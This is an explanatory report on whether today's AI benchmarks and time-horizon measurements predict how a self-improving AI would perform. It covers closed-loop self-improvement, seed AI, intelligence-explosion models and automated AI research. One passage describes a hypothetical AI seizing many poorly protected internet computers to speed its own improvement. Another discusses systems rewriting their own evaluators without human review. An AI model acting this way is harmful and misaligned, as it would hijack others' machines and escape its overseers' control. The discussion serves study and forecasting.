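# Whether today's AI systems show how well a self-improving AI would perform

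## Open-loop and closed-loop AI, and what it means to measure them

A self-improving AI is a system that changes itself, or builds its own successor, and keeps the changes that make it better. No one has yet built one that does this without people. At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people decide what to try, judge the results and release the next version of a model, while AI systems do a growing share of the work in between. Nearly all measurements of AI performance come from models developed this way. Researchers disagree about whether these measurements indicate how well a system would perform if it ran the process itself, partly because they mean different things by "self-improvement".

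### Open and closed loops

The terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with getting machines to do what their users want. In an open-loop system, the input does not depend on the output. MIT's *What is Control Theory?*, a course page, gives the example of a toaster that runs for a fixed time set by a dial, whether the bread is frozen or fresh. A toaster that measured the colour of the bread and cut the power at the right shade would be a closed-loop system, because the colour of the toast would control the heat.

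Most closed loops in engineering adjust what a machine does without changing its design. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that manufacturing plants have run closed-loop controllers containing neural networks since the mid-1990s, within limits that engineers set on how far and how fast the controller can move anything. Self-improvement needs a loop that also changes the system itself. In this sense, an AI system is in an open loop when its results don't change it unless people step in. It is in a closed loop when its results change how it or its successor works without people making the change.

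According to the essay, no real system is wholly open-loop, because nobody can completely isolate a physical system's inputs from its outputs. Engineers make systems open-loop for practical purposes by having them ignore weak or unexpected signals. Whether an AI is open-loop also depends on what one counts as part of the system. A language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never change is open-loop, but the same model with access to notes from its earlier sessions can behave differently because of what happened in those sessions. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed-loop one if someone connects them.

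Another commenter thought the essay's definition too loose, because a chatbot always receives its own earlier words as input, and on the simplest reading that would already count as feedback. In this commenter's view, feedback must be an evaluation of the output against some objective. This correction is useful because it introduces the evaluator, which matters throughout the debate. The evaluator is whatever determines whether a change is an improvement, and it can be a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. The essay's author accepted that closure comes in degrees, depending on how much information returns to the system and how extensively the system uses it.

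### Four loops that an AI system can close

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The system improves its behaviour while in use in 393 papers, its weights through further training in 340, its evaluator in 318, and the research process itself in 139. The remaining 60 papers deal with theory and safety. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change, while with a "human on the loop", an automatic signal drives the changes and people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

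Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop, and fully closed cases are rare in every category. The counts are rough, since a single annotator checked a largely automatic classification. They also leave out AI companies' unpublished work, which likely includes the most advanced work.

For prediction, it helps to separate four loops by what changes and how long the change lasts. Chen and colleagues group self-correction with the rewriting of an agent's surrounding software because both happen while the system is in use. They belong in separate categories here because self-corrections disappear when the task ends, while changes to the software can build up for months.

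**Correcting itself within a task.** A coding agent writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. In 2026, AI systems routinely close this loop, while a person sets the task and reviews the result. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the agent's improvements to its answer do not carry over to the next task.

How well this works depends heavily on the feedback. According to Chen and colleagues, an influential study by Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make a right answer wrong by trying. In the later Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with nothing external to check it against. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, and the models were largely rephrasing themselves. Adding a single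 verification step in the third round made informational change rise again.

**Training on its own outputs.** In the basic recipe, a model produces many solutions to a problem, a program keeps those that reach the correct answer, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. In some versions the model also generates the problems. The gains persist because they are in the weights. Within a training run, no person needs to look at the individual examples, so this part of the loop is closed. People still choose the recipe, start the run and decide whether the new model replaces the old one. Chen and colleagues call "on-policy self-distillation" the most closed form in routine use. In this method, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information, such as a worked solution.

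**Rewriting its scaffold.** A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it work as an agent. Unlike the weights, it consists of text and code that a model can read and edit, so it is the easiest part of an agent for the agent to change. Several research agents rewrite their own code, but in most experiments only a single component changes, in a sandbox, and whether the change is kept depends on a benchmark that people chose.

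The agents are also not yet very good at some of this, such as writing useful procedures. On SkillsBench, which tests the written procedures that agents load as "skills", those written by humans raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. Other groups have since tried to close that gap, mostly by giving the model better feedback on the procedures it writes.

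**Doing the research that produces its successor.** People still close this loop, though they do less of the work than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from mid-2026, divides model development into engineering and research. By then, Anthropic's model Claude was writing most of the company's code and could match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified. People still largely decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In one safety project, Claude-based agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

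The closest published example of a fully closed loop is an autonomous system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. Post-training is the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. People had still supplied the objective and the range of options to search.

Chen and colleagues also treat the evaluator as something a system can improve. They consider a system that rewrites its own definition of "better", with nobody reviewing the result, the most consequential case in their grid. Their main distinction is between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the improvement process itself. Almost everything researchers have demonstrated so far is bounded self-refinement.

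### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for an AI built to start a chain of improvements by understanding and improving its own design. The LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Such an AI might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many iterations.

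The chain makes the improvement recursive. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in a survey of self-improving software, likewise separates getting better from getting better at getting better. A system can improve a lot without becoming any better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues cite a diagnosis of "scientific amnesia" in industrial training pipelines that repeatedly retrained a model on human preferences. Each round improved the model, which kept the behaviours it had learned, but no knowledge accumulated about how to run the next round, so the method of improvement stayed the same.

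*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) arranges the causes of a mind's performance in levels, from the process that designed its thinking machinery (natural selection for humans, programmers for an AI) to the problem it is working on. If someone asks an AI for a chess program, the AI works on that problem without changing its own machinery. But if someone asks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. Its work on the problem is then also the process that designs it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with human progress, in which people invented farming and science while their brains stayed roughly constant.

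The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this identified anything special. In the discussion under Hanson (2008), *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, he asked for a precise definition. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive process has a new feedback loop from the final output of a chain of optimizations to the design of an optimizing process near the start. Hanson replied that economies acquire such loops too, since better transport allows more specialization, including in transport. This seems right as an objection to the wording. Yudkowsky's case has to rest on which process gets redesigned, and on his view that the algorithms of thought matter far more than the knowledge people build up with them.

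Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, but many people now use the phrase much more broadly, for any arrangement in which AI systems help to train later ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, said of OpenAI's fondness for the abbreviation RSI that "it's their new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the industry's older name for its goal.

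The difference between the narrow and broad senses affects what evaluators can measure. Today's models have no special insight into their own weights, and they do AI research much as human researchers do, by writing code, preparing data, running experiments on other models and reading the results. An improvement takes effect only after a person or system trains and deploys a new model. This takes time and a lot of computing power, and it produces a series of separate models that evaluators can test one by one. A program that edited its own algorithms while running would have no such points for testing unless its designers added them. Evidence about automated research therefore applies to seed AI only to the extent that the slow loop of retraining and the fast loop of self-editing behave alike.

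### What a capability measurement is

Most measurements of AI capability are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to reproduce the paper's results. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

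Benchmark scores stop being informative once models do very well. Anthropic reports that within two years, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it, which means scoring close to 100%. Many benchmarks saturate somewhat lower because some of their questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

The time horizon is meant to get round this by putting tasks of very different sizes on one scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same set, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though it may finish them much sooner. The time horizon of the best models has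 risen from minutes in early 2024 to more than half a day in 2026.

Both kinds of number measure a model together with its scaffold, its budget and its elicitation, which is the effort evaluators spend on getting the model to perform at its best. The same weights give different results when any of these changes.

A conventional benchmark score also measures a system with only one of the four loops closed. During a typical run the agent can correct itself within a task, so the score already includes some benefit from that loop. But the weights are frozen, the scaffold usually stays as the evaluators set it up, and nothing the agent learns on one task goes into building its successor. Evaluators do test parts of the research loop. With each release, Anthropic gives its model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same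 checks. This is a good test of one step, but the goal and the measure of success are fixed beforehand, and in an actual research programme somebody has to come up with both.

### Three separate predictions

Whether today's measurements would predict a self-improving AI's performance is three questions, and an answer to one need not apply to the others. If P(t) is the system's performance at some task, and t is the time since people stopped making the changes, the three questions are how high P(0) is, how fast P rises, and at what level it stops rising.

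The starting level, P(0), looks like the easiest to measure, because the first closed-loop system will presumably use models much like those that evaluators have already tested. But the system will also have to do the work that people do now, and the usual tests supply that part ready-made. Some of this work can be tested. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and paired with reviewers' ratings of how sound they were. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals, and the benchmark's builders concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to do the first screening alone. SoundnessBench tests how well a model judges a direction that someone has already proposed. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from deciding which questions to consider, or noticing that a question is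 no longer worth answering, and they found no benchmark for either.

The rate of improvement is harder to measure. A single test of one model gives no information about it. Tests of successive models do give a rate, but people helped develop those models, and removing the people could raise or lower it. They may slow the process down. Anthropic reports, for example, that human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. But they may also keep the process moving in a useful direction. A capability score can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures how good a model is, not how much that model contributes to the next one.

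The ceiling is harder still, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose performance follows the logistic equation, the standard formula for an S-shaped curve:

dP/dt = gP(1 − P/L)

Here g is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While P is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, whatever the value of L. A system at 1% of its ceiling grows at a proportional rate of 0.99g, and one at 0.1% grows at 0.999g. These rates differ by less than one per cent, well within the error of any existing test, although the second system has about ten times as far to go. Anthropic accepts that the exponential trends in its own data may turn out to be S-curves, and says it has not yet seen them bend. On this model, we would not expect to see a bend until the ceiling was fairly close. A levelling-off in benchmark scores would not prove that a system was near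 its ceiling either, since scores level off near 100% even if the system keeps improving.

Evidence about the ceiling may have to come from something other than the trend, and Chen and colleagues think it should come from the evaluator. In the work they surveyed, self-improvement went furthest where a proof checker or a running program could test whether a change was good, less far where another model judged the change, and least far where the system relied on its own confidence. They present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

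## The argument that self-improvement will make performance jump

The oldest position in this debate is that performance will jump once an AI takes over improving itself, so measurements of AI systems developed by people are a poor guide to how well a self-improving one would perform. In an early version of this argument, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

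I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

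The premises imply that the machine could build something better than people could, but not that later improvements will be large. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the original machine. An explosion requires the gains not to shrink so quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers named this missing premise the "proportionality thesis", in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to the thesis, if a system's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount. Yudkowsky tries to show in much of his writing on the subject that something like this is true.

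### Weak and strong self-improvement

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process works on a stock of things that help one another. In human culture, for example, knowledge has grown exponentially while brains have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, additions to the stock also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that works this way and proposed seed AI as the way to create one.

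If he is right, the whole history of technology shows only weak self-improvement, and its growth curves may not apply to a seed AI. He thought a seed AI might progress more slowly than exponentially at first, while it was still unintelligent, and faster than exponentially later.

Yudkowsky expected the work to pass from programmers to the AI in stages. At first, the AI is no more help than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design. Then it can improve a few of its own components, but so slightly that the main benefit is showing the programmers how the project is going. In the third stage, it does a significant share of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. Eventually the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, although the programmers are still better at it or have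 more time. The obvious next step is for the AI to match and then overtake them. Anthropic's account of its own work in mid-2026 seems closest to the third stage, with the AI doing much of the work and people supplying the ideas.

During most of these stages, an AI's improvements to itself do little to help it improve further. An AI that has improved one of its components can try to improve it again whenever it becomes more intelligent. But if it is responsible for only a few small components, the second round of improvements will be small too. Progress at this point depends mostly on how good the programmers are.

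Whether this changes depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question. At any level of intelligence, an AI can see a certain number of ways to improve itself. The question is whether, after making all of those improvements, it is intelligent enough to see a new set that will take it to the next level. If not, it stops until the programmers help it. If so, and the same holds at each later level, it can keep improving without them.

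He also describes this as a domino effect, in which the full effect of an improvement includes the improvements it triggers, the ones those trigger, and so on. Measuring only the direct effect of a change is like weighing one domino, which doesn't show how closely the others are spaced. An evaluator could know exactly how much a change had raised an AI's score without knowing whether it would lead to further improvements.

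Early self-improving programs soon stopped improving. An optimizing compiler can optimize its own code and then run perhaps 50% faster, but it still finds the same optimizations, so a second pass gains nothing. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It made some useful changes, used those to make a few more, and then ran out of improvements.

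### Compound interest and chain reactions

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one comparison, he contrasted simple and compound interest. Suppose someone has $100,000 in bonds that pay 5% a year. If they spend the interest, they receive $5,000 every year and their total gains grow linearly. If they use it to buy more bonds, their gains grow exponentially. After two years, the principal plus all interest received is $110,000 in the first case and $110,250 in the second. After fifty years, the totals are $350,000 and about $1.15 million.

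Yudkowsky wrote this as a change from one kind of equation to another:

y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

In the equation on the left, y depends only on how much time has passed, while in the one on the right, y's growth rate depends on how much has already accumulated. If f multiplies by a constant m, then y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Growth is exponential only if the reinvestment continues. Someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond and spends the $500 it pays has raised their income once, much as the compiler sped itself up once.

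His other comparison was with nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9994, a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.0006, they become about 400,000. Raising k by roughly a tenth of one per cent can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

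For AI, the loop gain k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces when it is fed back. If k stays constant and below 1, an improvement and all the further improvements that follow from it add up to 1/(1 − k) times the original. That is twice for k = 0.5, ten times for k = 0.9 and a hundred times for k = 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

The first artificial chain reaction shows that extrapolating from past measurements can give the wrong prediction. According to Yudkowsky, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite in December 1942. Each time they pulled it out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then settled. Anyone going by the graph alone would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this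 time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Fermi could predict this because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. With the right theory, the plateaus were informative too, because their height is proportional to 1/(1 − k), which rises steeply as k approaches 1. Yudkowsky adds that he isn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium, and that nobody understands AI design well enough to calculate such a threshold. The story shows that measurements of a system can be reassuring shortly before its behaviour changes, but it doesn't show whether AI has a similar threshold.

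Yudkowsky sorts views about self-improvement by the value of k they imply. A k below 1 leads to an "intelligence fizzle". One argument for a fizzle is that each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, so an AI gains only the logarithm of the work it invests. Investing 1,000 units of work yields a gain of about 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the total only to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. A k slightly above 1 leads to an "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up the world economy without any one system getting far ahead. A k well above 1, with a short cycle, leads to an explosion.

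The length of the cycle matters as much as k does. Fermi's reaction was slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories will improve far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software or rent computers. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% every hour. If the investor keeps reinvesting, the hourly one grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

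An AI could also cross the threshold without a new idea about how to improve itself. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that expects to need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over large numbers of poorly protected computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement runs on all that hardware and so has a larger effect. He compared this with piling more uranium onto a reactor, which raises k without changing the physics.

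### The chip engineers

Yudkowsky's most detailed example was Moore's Law, which he treated as a doubling of computing power every eighteen months. Another participant in the discussion had argued that Moore's Law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much progress would change if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, or received computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes. He guessed that the next doubling might take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the future ones. He thought the feedback was real but weak, because computer speed wasn't the main thing holding the engineers back.

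Now suppose the engineers are software running on the chips they design. When chip speed doubles, they think twice as fast. The first doubling takes 18 months. The next also takes 18 months of the engineers' time, but only 9 calendar months, and the one after that takes 4.5. Any number of doublings fits within 36 months, because 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36.

The continuous version uses the equation from the bond example. Let s be the speed of the chips and y the total time the engineers have spent thinking. For human engineers y is the same as calendar time t, and in suitable units s = e^t. Once the engineers run on their own chips, y increases at the rate s, so

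dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant set by the starting point, and the speed of the chips is 1/(C − t). As t approaches C, both become infinite. With an eighteen-month doubling time, C comes to about 26 months. This is less than the 36 months in the step-by-step version because the engineers speed up continuously instead of getting faster chips only when each doubling is complete.

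No real computer can become infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky expected physical limits to prevent it. He also allowed that progress might stall along the way. But if the engineers were themselves software running at 64 times human speed, a stall that lasted ten years for them would take about eight weeks of calendar time.

Past data on chip speed are equally consistent with exponential growth in calendar time and with exponential growth in the time engineers spend thinking. Every chip so far has come from engineers who think at human speed, so calendar time and thinking time have always advanced together. More data of the same sort wouldn't show which hypothesis is right, because the two make the same predictions until the engineers themselves think faster.

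Yudkowsky recalls questioning the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart in which Moore's Law continued at its usual rate even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more fundamental than the people who produce it, and that faster engineers should speed it up.

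Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. In the United States, inflation and unemployment tended to move in opposite directions while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour that produces the trend. In Yudkowsky's view, having AI systems do the research that improves them is a change of this kind.

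Other hypotheses fit too, besides Yudkowsky's two. He notes that Intel's researcher-hours and spending also grew exponentially while Moore's Law held. Chip speed may therefore depend on total research effort, the number of experiments, or how quickly people can build factories, and some of these would not speed up much just because the engineers thought faster. He accepted a version of this in 2008, when he said that if physical sensors and manipulators were the bottleneck, their speed should go into the equation instead.

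He called the example unrealistic and not even very interesting, since it makes minds faster without making them smarter. He doubted that anyone could solve such equations to get "anything like a description of a self-improving AI". He used them to explain that he didn't expect past trends to continue because the "future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

### Does it show that the trend will fail?

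The chip example shows that a trend can fit all the data and still fail once the technology starts improving itself, but not that the trend for AI will fail or that performance will rise above it. A jump requires the returns to self-improvement to be high enough, and to stay high for long enough.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that folding a series of growth processes back on itself "should either flatline or blow up". He argued that steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Hanson replied that economies usually grow exponentially despite their feedback loops.

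A simple family of equations also suggests that the middle ground is wider than Yudkowsky thought. Suppose that

dy/dt = y^a

If a = 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, y becomes infinite in a finite time, as it did for the chip engineers. If a is between 0 and 1, y keeps growing without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = ½ and a starting value of 1, y reaches 4 after two units of time, 36 after ten and 121 after twenty. Every value of a between 0 and 1 gives a similar result, somewhere between a flatline and an explosion. The choice between those two looks starker in the fission analogy because k is constant there. In research, k could fall gradually as the easy improvements run out.

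The same equations show that a closed loop can start out behind and later overtake the version without feedback. Yudkowsky told Hanson that with sublinear returns, the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but this is true only at first. If y = √t becomes dy/dt = √y, starting just above zero, the version with feedback is behind until t is about 2.5 and ahead after that. A weak system driving its own progress improves more slowly at first than it would under a steady outside force. A disappointing result soon after people step back would therefore not settle how the system would do later.

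Computer chips provide some evidence about a. Yudkowsky reports that computing power doubled faster than investment in producing it. If chip speed depends on total effort to date, a is above 1, and a chip industry running on its own chips would still explode. But this assumes that everything Intel paid for, including construction, would speed up along with the chips.

Yudkowsky's evidence about intelligence itself comes mainly from human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains using roughly constant methods, and better brains did not help it design the next ones, so it was an open loop in this report's terms. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed dramatically. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did human intelligence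 require an enormous increase in brain size, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

Natural selection is also a very inefficient way to design things. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky argues that if such a poor method kept producing improvements at a steady rate, an intelligent system that used each improvement to search for the next should improve at an accelerating rate.

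This is better evidence than the chip example because it bears on how difficult it is to improve intelligence. But it comes from a single lineage, with no agreed measure of how much more intelligent each species was. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide rising difficulty. He also accepts that what is hard for evolution may not be equally hard for engineers, and that we could only be looking back from a planet where intelligence did evolve. Above all, the record stops at the human level. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if improvement became difficult at exactly the point our species happened to reach. That is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the limit, but it gives much less idea of how difficult further improvement would be.

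### When the jump would begin

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would only have to be good at improving AI to cause an intelligence explosion. Good had assumed a machine that was better than people at everything, which is far more than Yudkowsky thinks is necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, through trial and error across an immense number of organisms. An AI might succeed by searching more cleverly than evolution and more extensively than human researchers, even if it was a worse computer scientist than they are.

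As an upper limit for the threshold, he suggested an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann that runs very fast and can work on many things at once. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guessed that the threshold lies well below this level and well above that of an improved compiler, but he was very uncertain.

If he is right, general tests of AI could give little warning of a jump. A system's improvements might become self-sustaining while it was still worse than people at persuasion, or at most other things. Tests of AI research ability would be more relevant, though they would also need to show whether one gain leads to another.

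### Neural networks and automated research

Today's leading AI systems differ from the seed AI that Yudkowsky described. They are neural networks, whose abilities are in weights that neither people nor the model can read as a programmer reads a program. Critics therefore object that the model can't find and correct mistakes by looking through its own design. Training each attempt at a successor can also cost many millions of dollars.

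The usual reply is that a model can still rewrite the ordinary programs that define the network's structure, prepare its data and run its training. Human researchers can't read the weights either, but they have made each generation of models better than the last. A model that could do their job would not need to understand itself any better than they understand it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organization Forethought, discusses the hypothesis that AI systems able to automate AI research and development would quickly produce more advanced AI, which would do the same in turn. Sceptics often object that new chips take too long to develop. The report responds that AI systems could become much more capable through better software alone, running on existing hardware.

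This reply seems right that the loop exists, but the objection still matters for how fast the loop runs. In the fission analogy, improvements that need a new training run are like the neutrons that are released late. They can sustain the reaction, but it would be slower than if an AI edited its own code, as Yudkowsky pictured. Training could also lower k if each successor needs more computing power than the last.

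If AI improves itself through automated research, it matters how much of that research AI has taken over. According to a separate argument, cost and productivity in any job change abruptly once AI is at least as good as people at every part of it. Until then, the work has to wait for people. After that, competition pushes organizations to remove people from the process, which causes the abrupt change.

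Performance could jump when AI takes over the last few per cent of a job. Suppose AI does its share 100 times faster than people, who do the rest at their usual pace. When AI does 90% of the work, the whole job goes about 9 times faster. At 99%, it goes about 50 times faster, and at 100% it goes 100 times faster. The rise is smooth, however, if AI takes over the last parts gradually. The speedup also depends on AI doing those parts well, and they may be the hardest.

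The extra speed from full automation would be a one-off gain in most jobs, but in AI research it would also apply to every later round of improvement. Ordinary test scores could easily fail to show this gain. If a test covered every part of the job equally, an AI that could do 99% of the work would score 99% and one that could do all of it would score 100%, even though the move to full automation would double the speed of the research.

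## The argument that a system learning from experience will outrun today's models

Performance could also jump without an AI redesigning itself. Some researchers expect the jump to come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human-written text. If they are right, tests of today's language models are a poor guide to a self-improving AI, because that AI will be a different kind of system.

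### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, set out a detailed version of this view in 2025. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He expects someone to find a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, that leads to superintelligence within about two years of first looking important. He thinks a small group could produce it with almost no warning.

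Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the brain's learning algorithm can't be enormously complicated. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is made of about 100 million units with much the same structure. With this one design, people invented farming, science and computers. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created one themselves. Byrnes concludes that an algorithm with these abilities exists and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

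This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that language models can't gain the same abilities in another way. Byrnes says he believes they can't, but doesn't argue for it.

He thinks of general intelligence as the ability to work out how to do something one doesn't yet know how to do. If a company wanted a language model to run a restaurant, he would expect the company to collect emails and files from successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Human owners don't learn the job that way. A system that kept learning on the job might fail a test one week and pass it the next without anyone having changed it, so its score on a given day would not measure what it could learn to do.

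Byrnes expects the last stage to be quick because the new system, unlike language models, wouldn't become useful early by imitating human text. It would learn from scratch and attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't. Byrnes thinks anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from reaching that point. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the equivalent figure in the millions. He also guesses that training would take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the language models of 2022, so one gaming graphics card might be enough.

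He explains how this differs from the usual argument with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the usual argument, optimization power grows because AI joins in the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to fall when someone finds the right algorithm, which would cause a jump even if the research effort stayed the same. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement. He thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at nearly everything else too, and improving itself would only shorten an already short period.

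### The limits of human data

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data limits what AI can achieve. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they expect the supply of high-quality human data to run out and think some breakthroughs can't come from such data. They want agents that learn over long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act in the world as well as talk, and plan from what they have experienced. The agents' rewards would come from the effects of their actions, not from people's opinions of those actions. An early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that, according to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning through repeated interaction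 with a proof checker.

AI companies already train language models partly in this way, by rewarding them for solving tasks with checkable answers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel explains why this training still depends on human data. A model can learn from its own successes only if it already has some chance of succeeding. To give it that chance, companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill to write worked examples and marking schemes. The model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task.

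Patel's argument is about sample efficiency, how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). He calls this close to a million-fold difference, although at the lower end of his range it is about 50,000-fold. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars are trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience count as training.

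One possible answer is that larger models need less data, and the brain is larger than any current model. The usual formula for a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a model makes the best use of its computing budget, the A term is then about 0.82 times the size of the B term. An infinitely large model would have no A term at all, so its B term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. This reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is close to Patel's figure of ten and far short of the gap he describes.

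The calculation depends on loss being a fair measure. In the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast, one reader pointed out that people would be very bad at predicting the next token, and that a language model can pick up a new language from material in its prompt faster than a person could. Another noted that a small fall in loss might make a model learn new tasks much faster.

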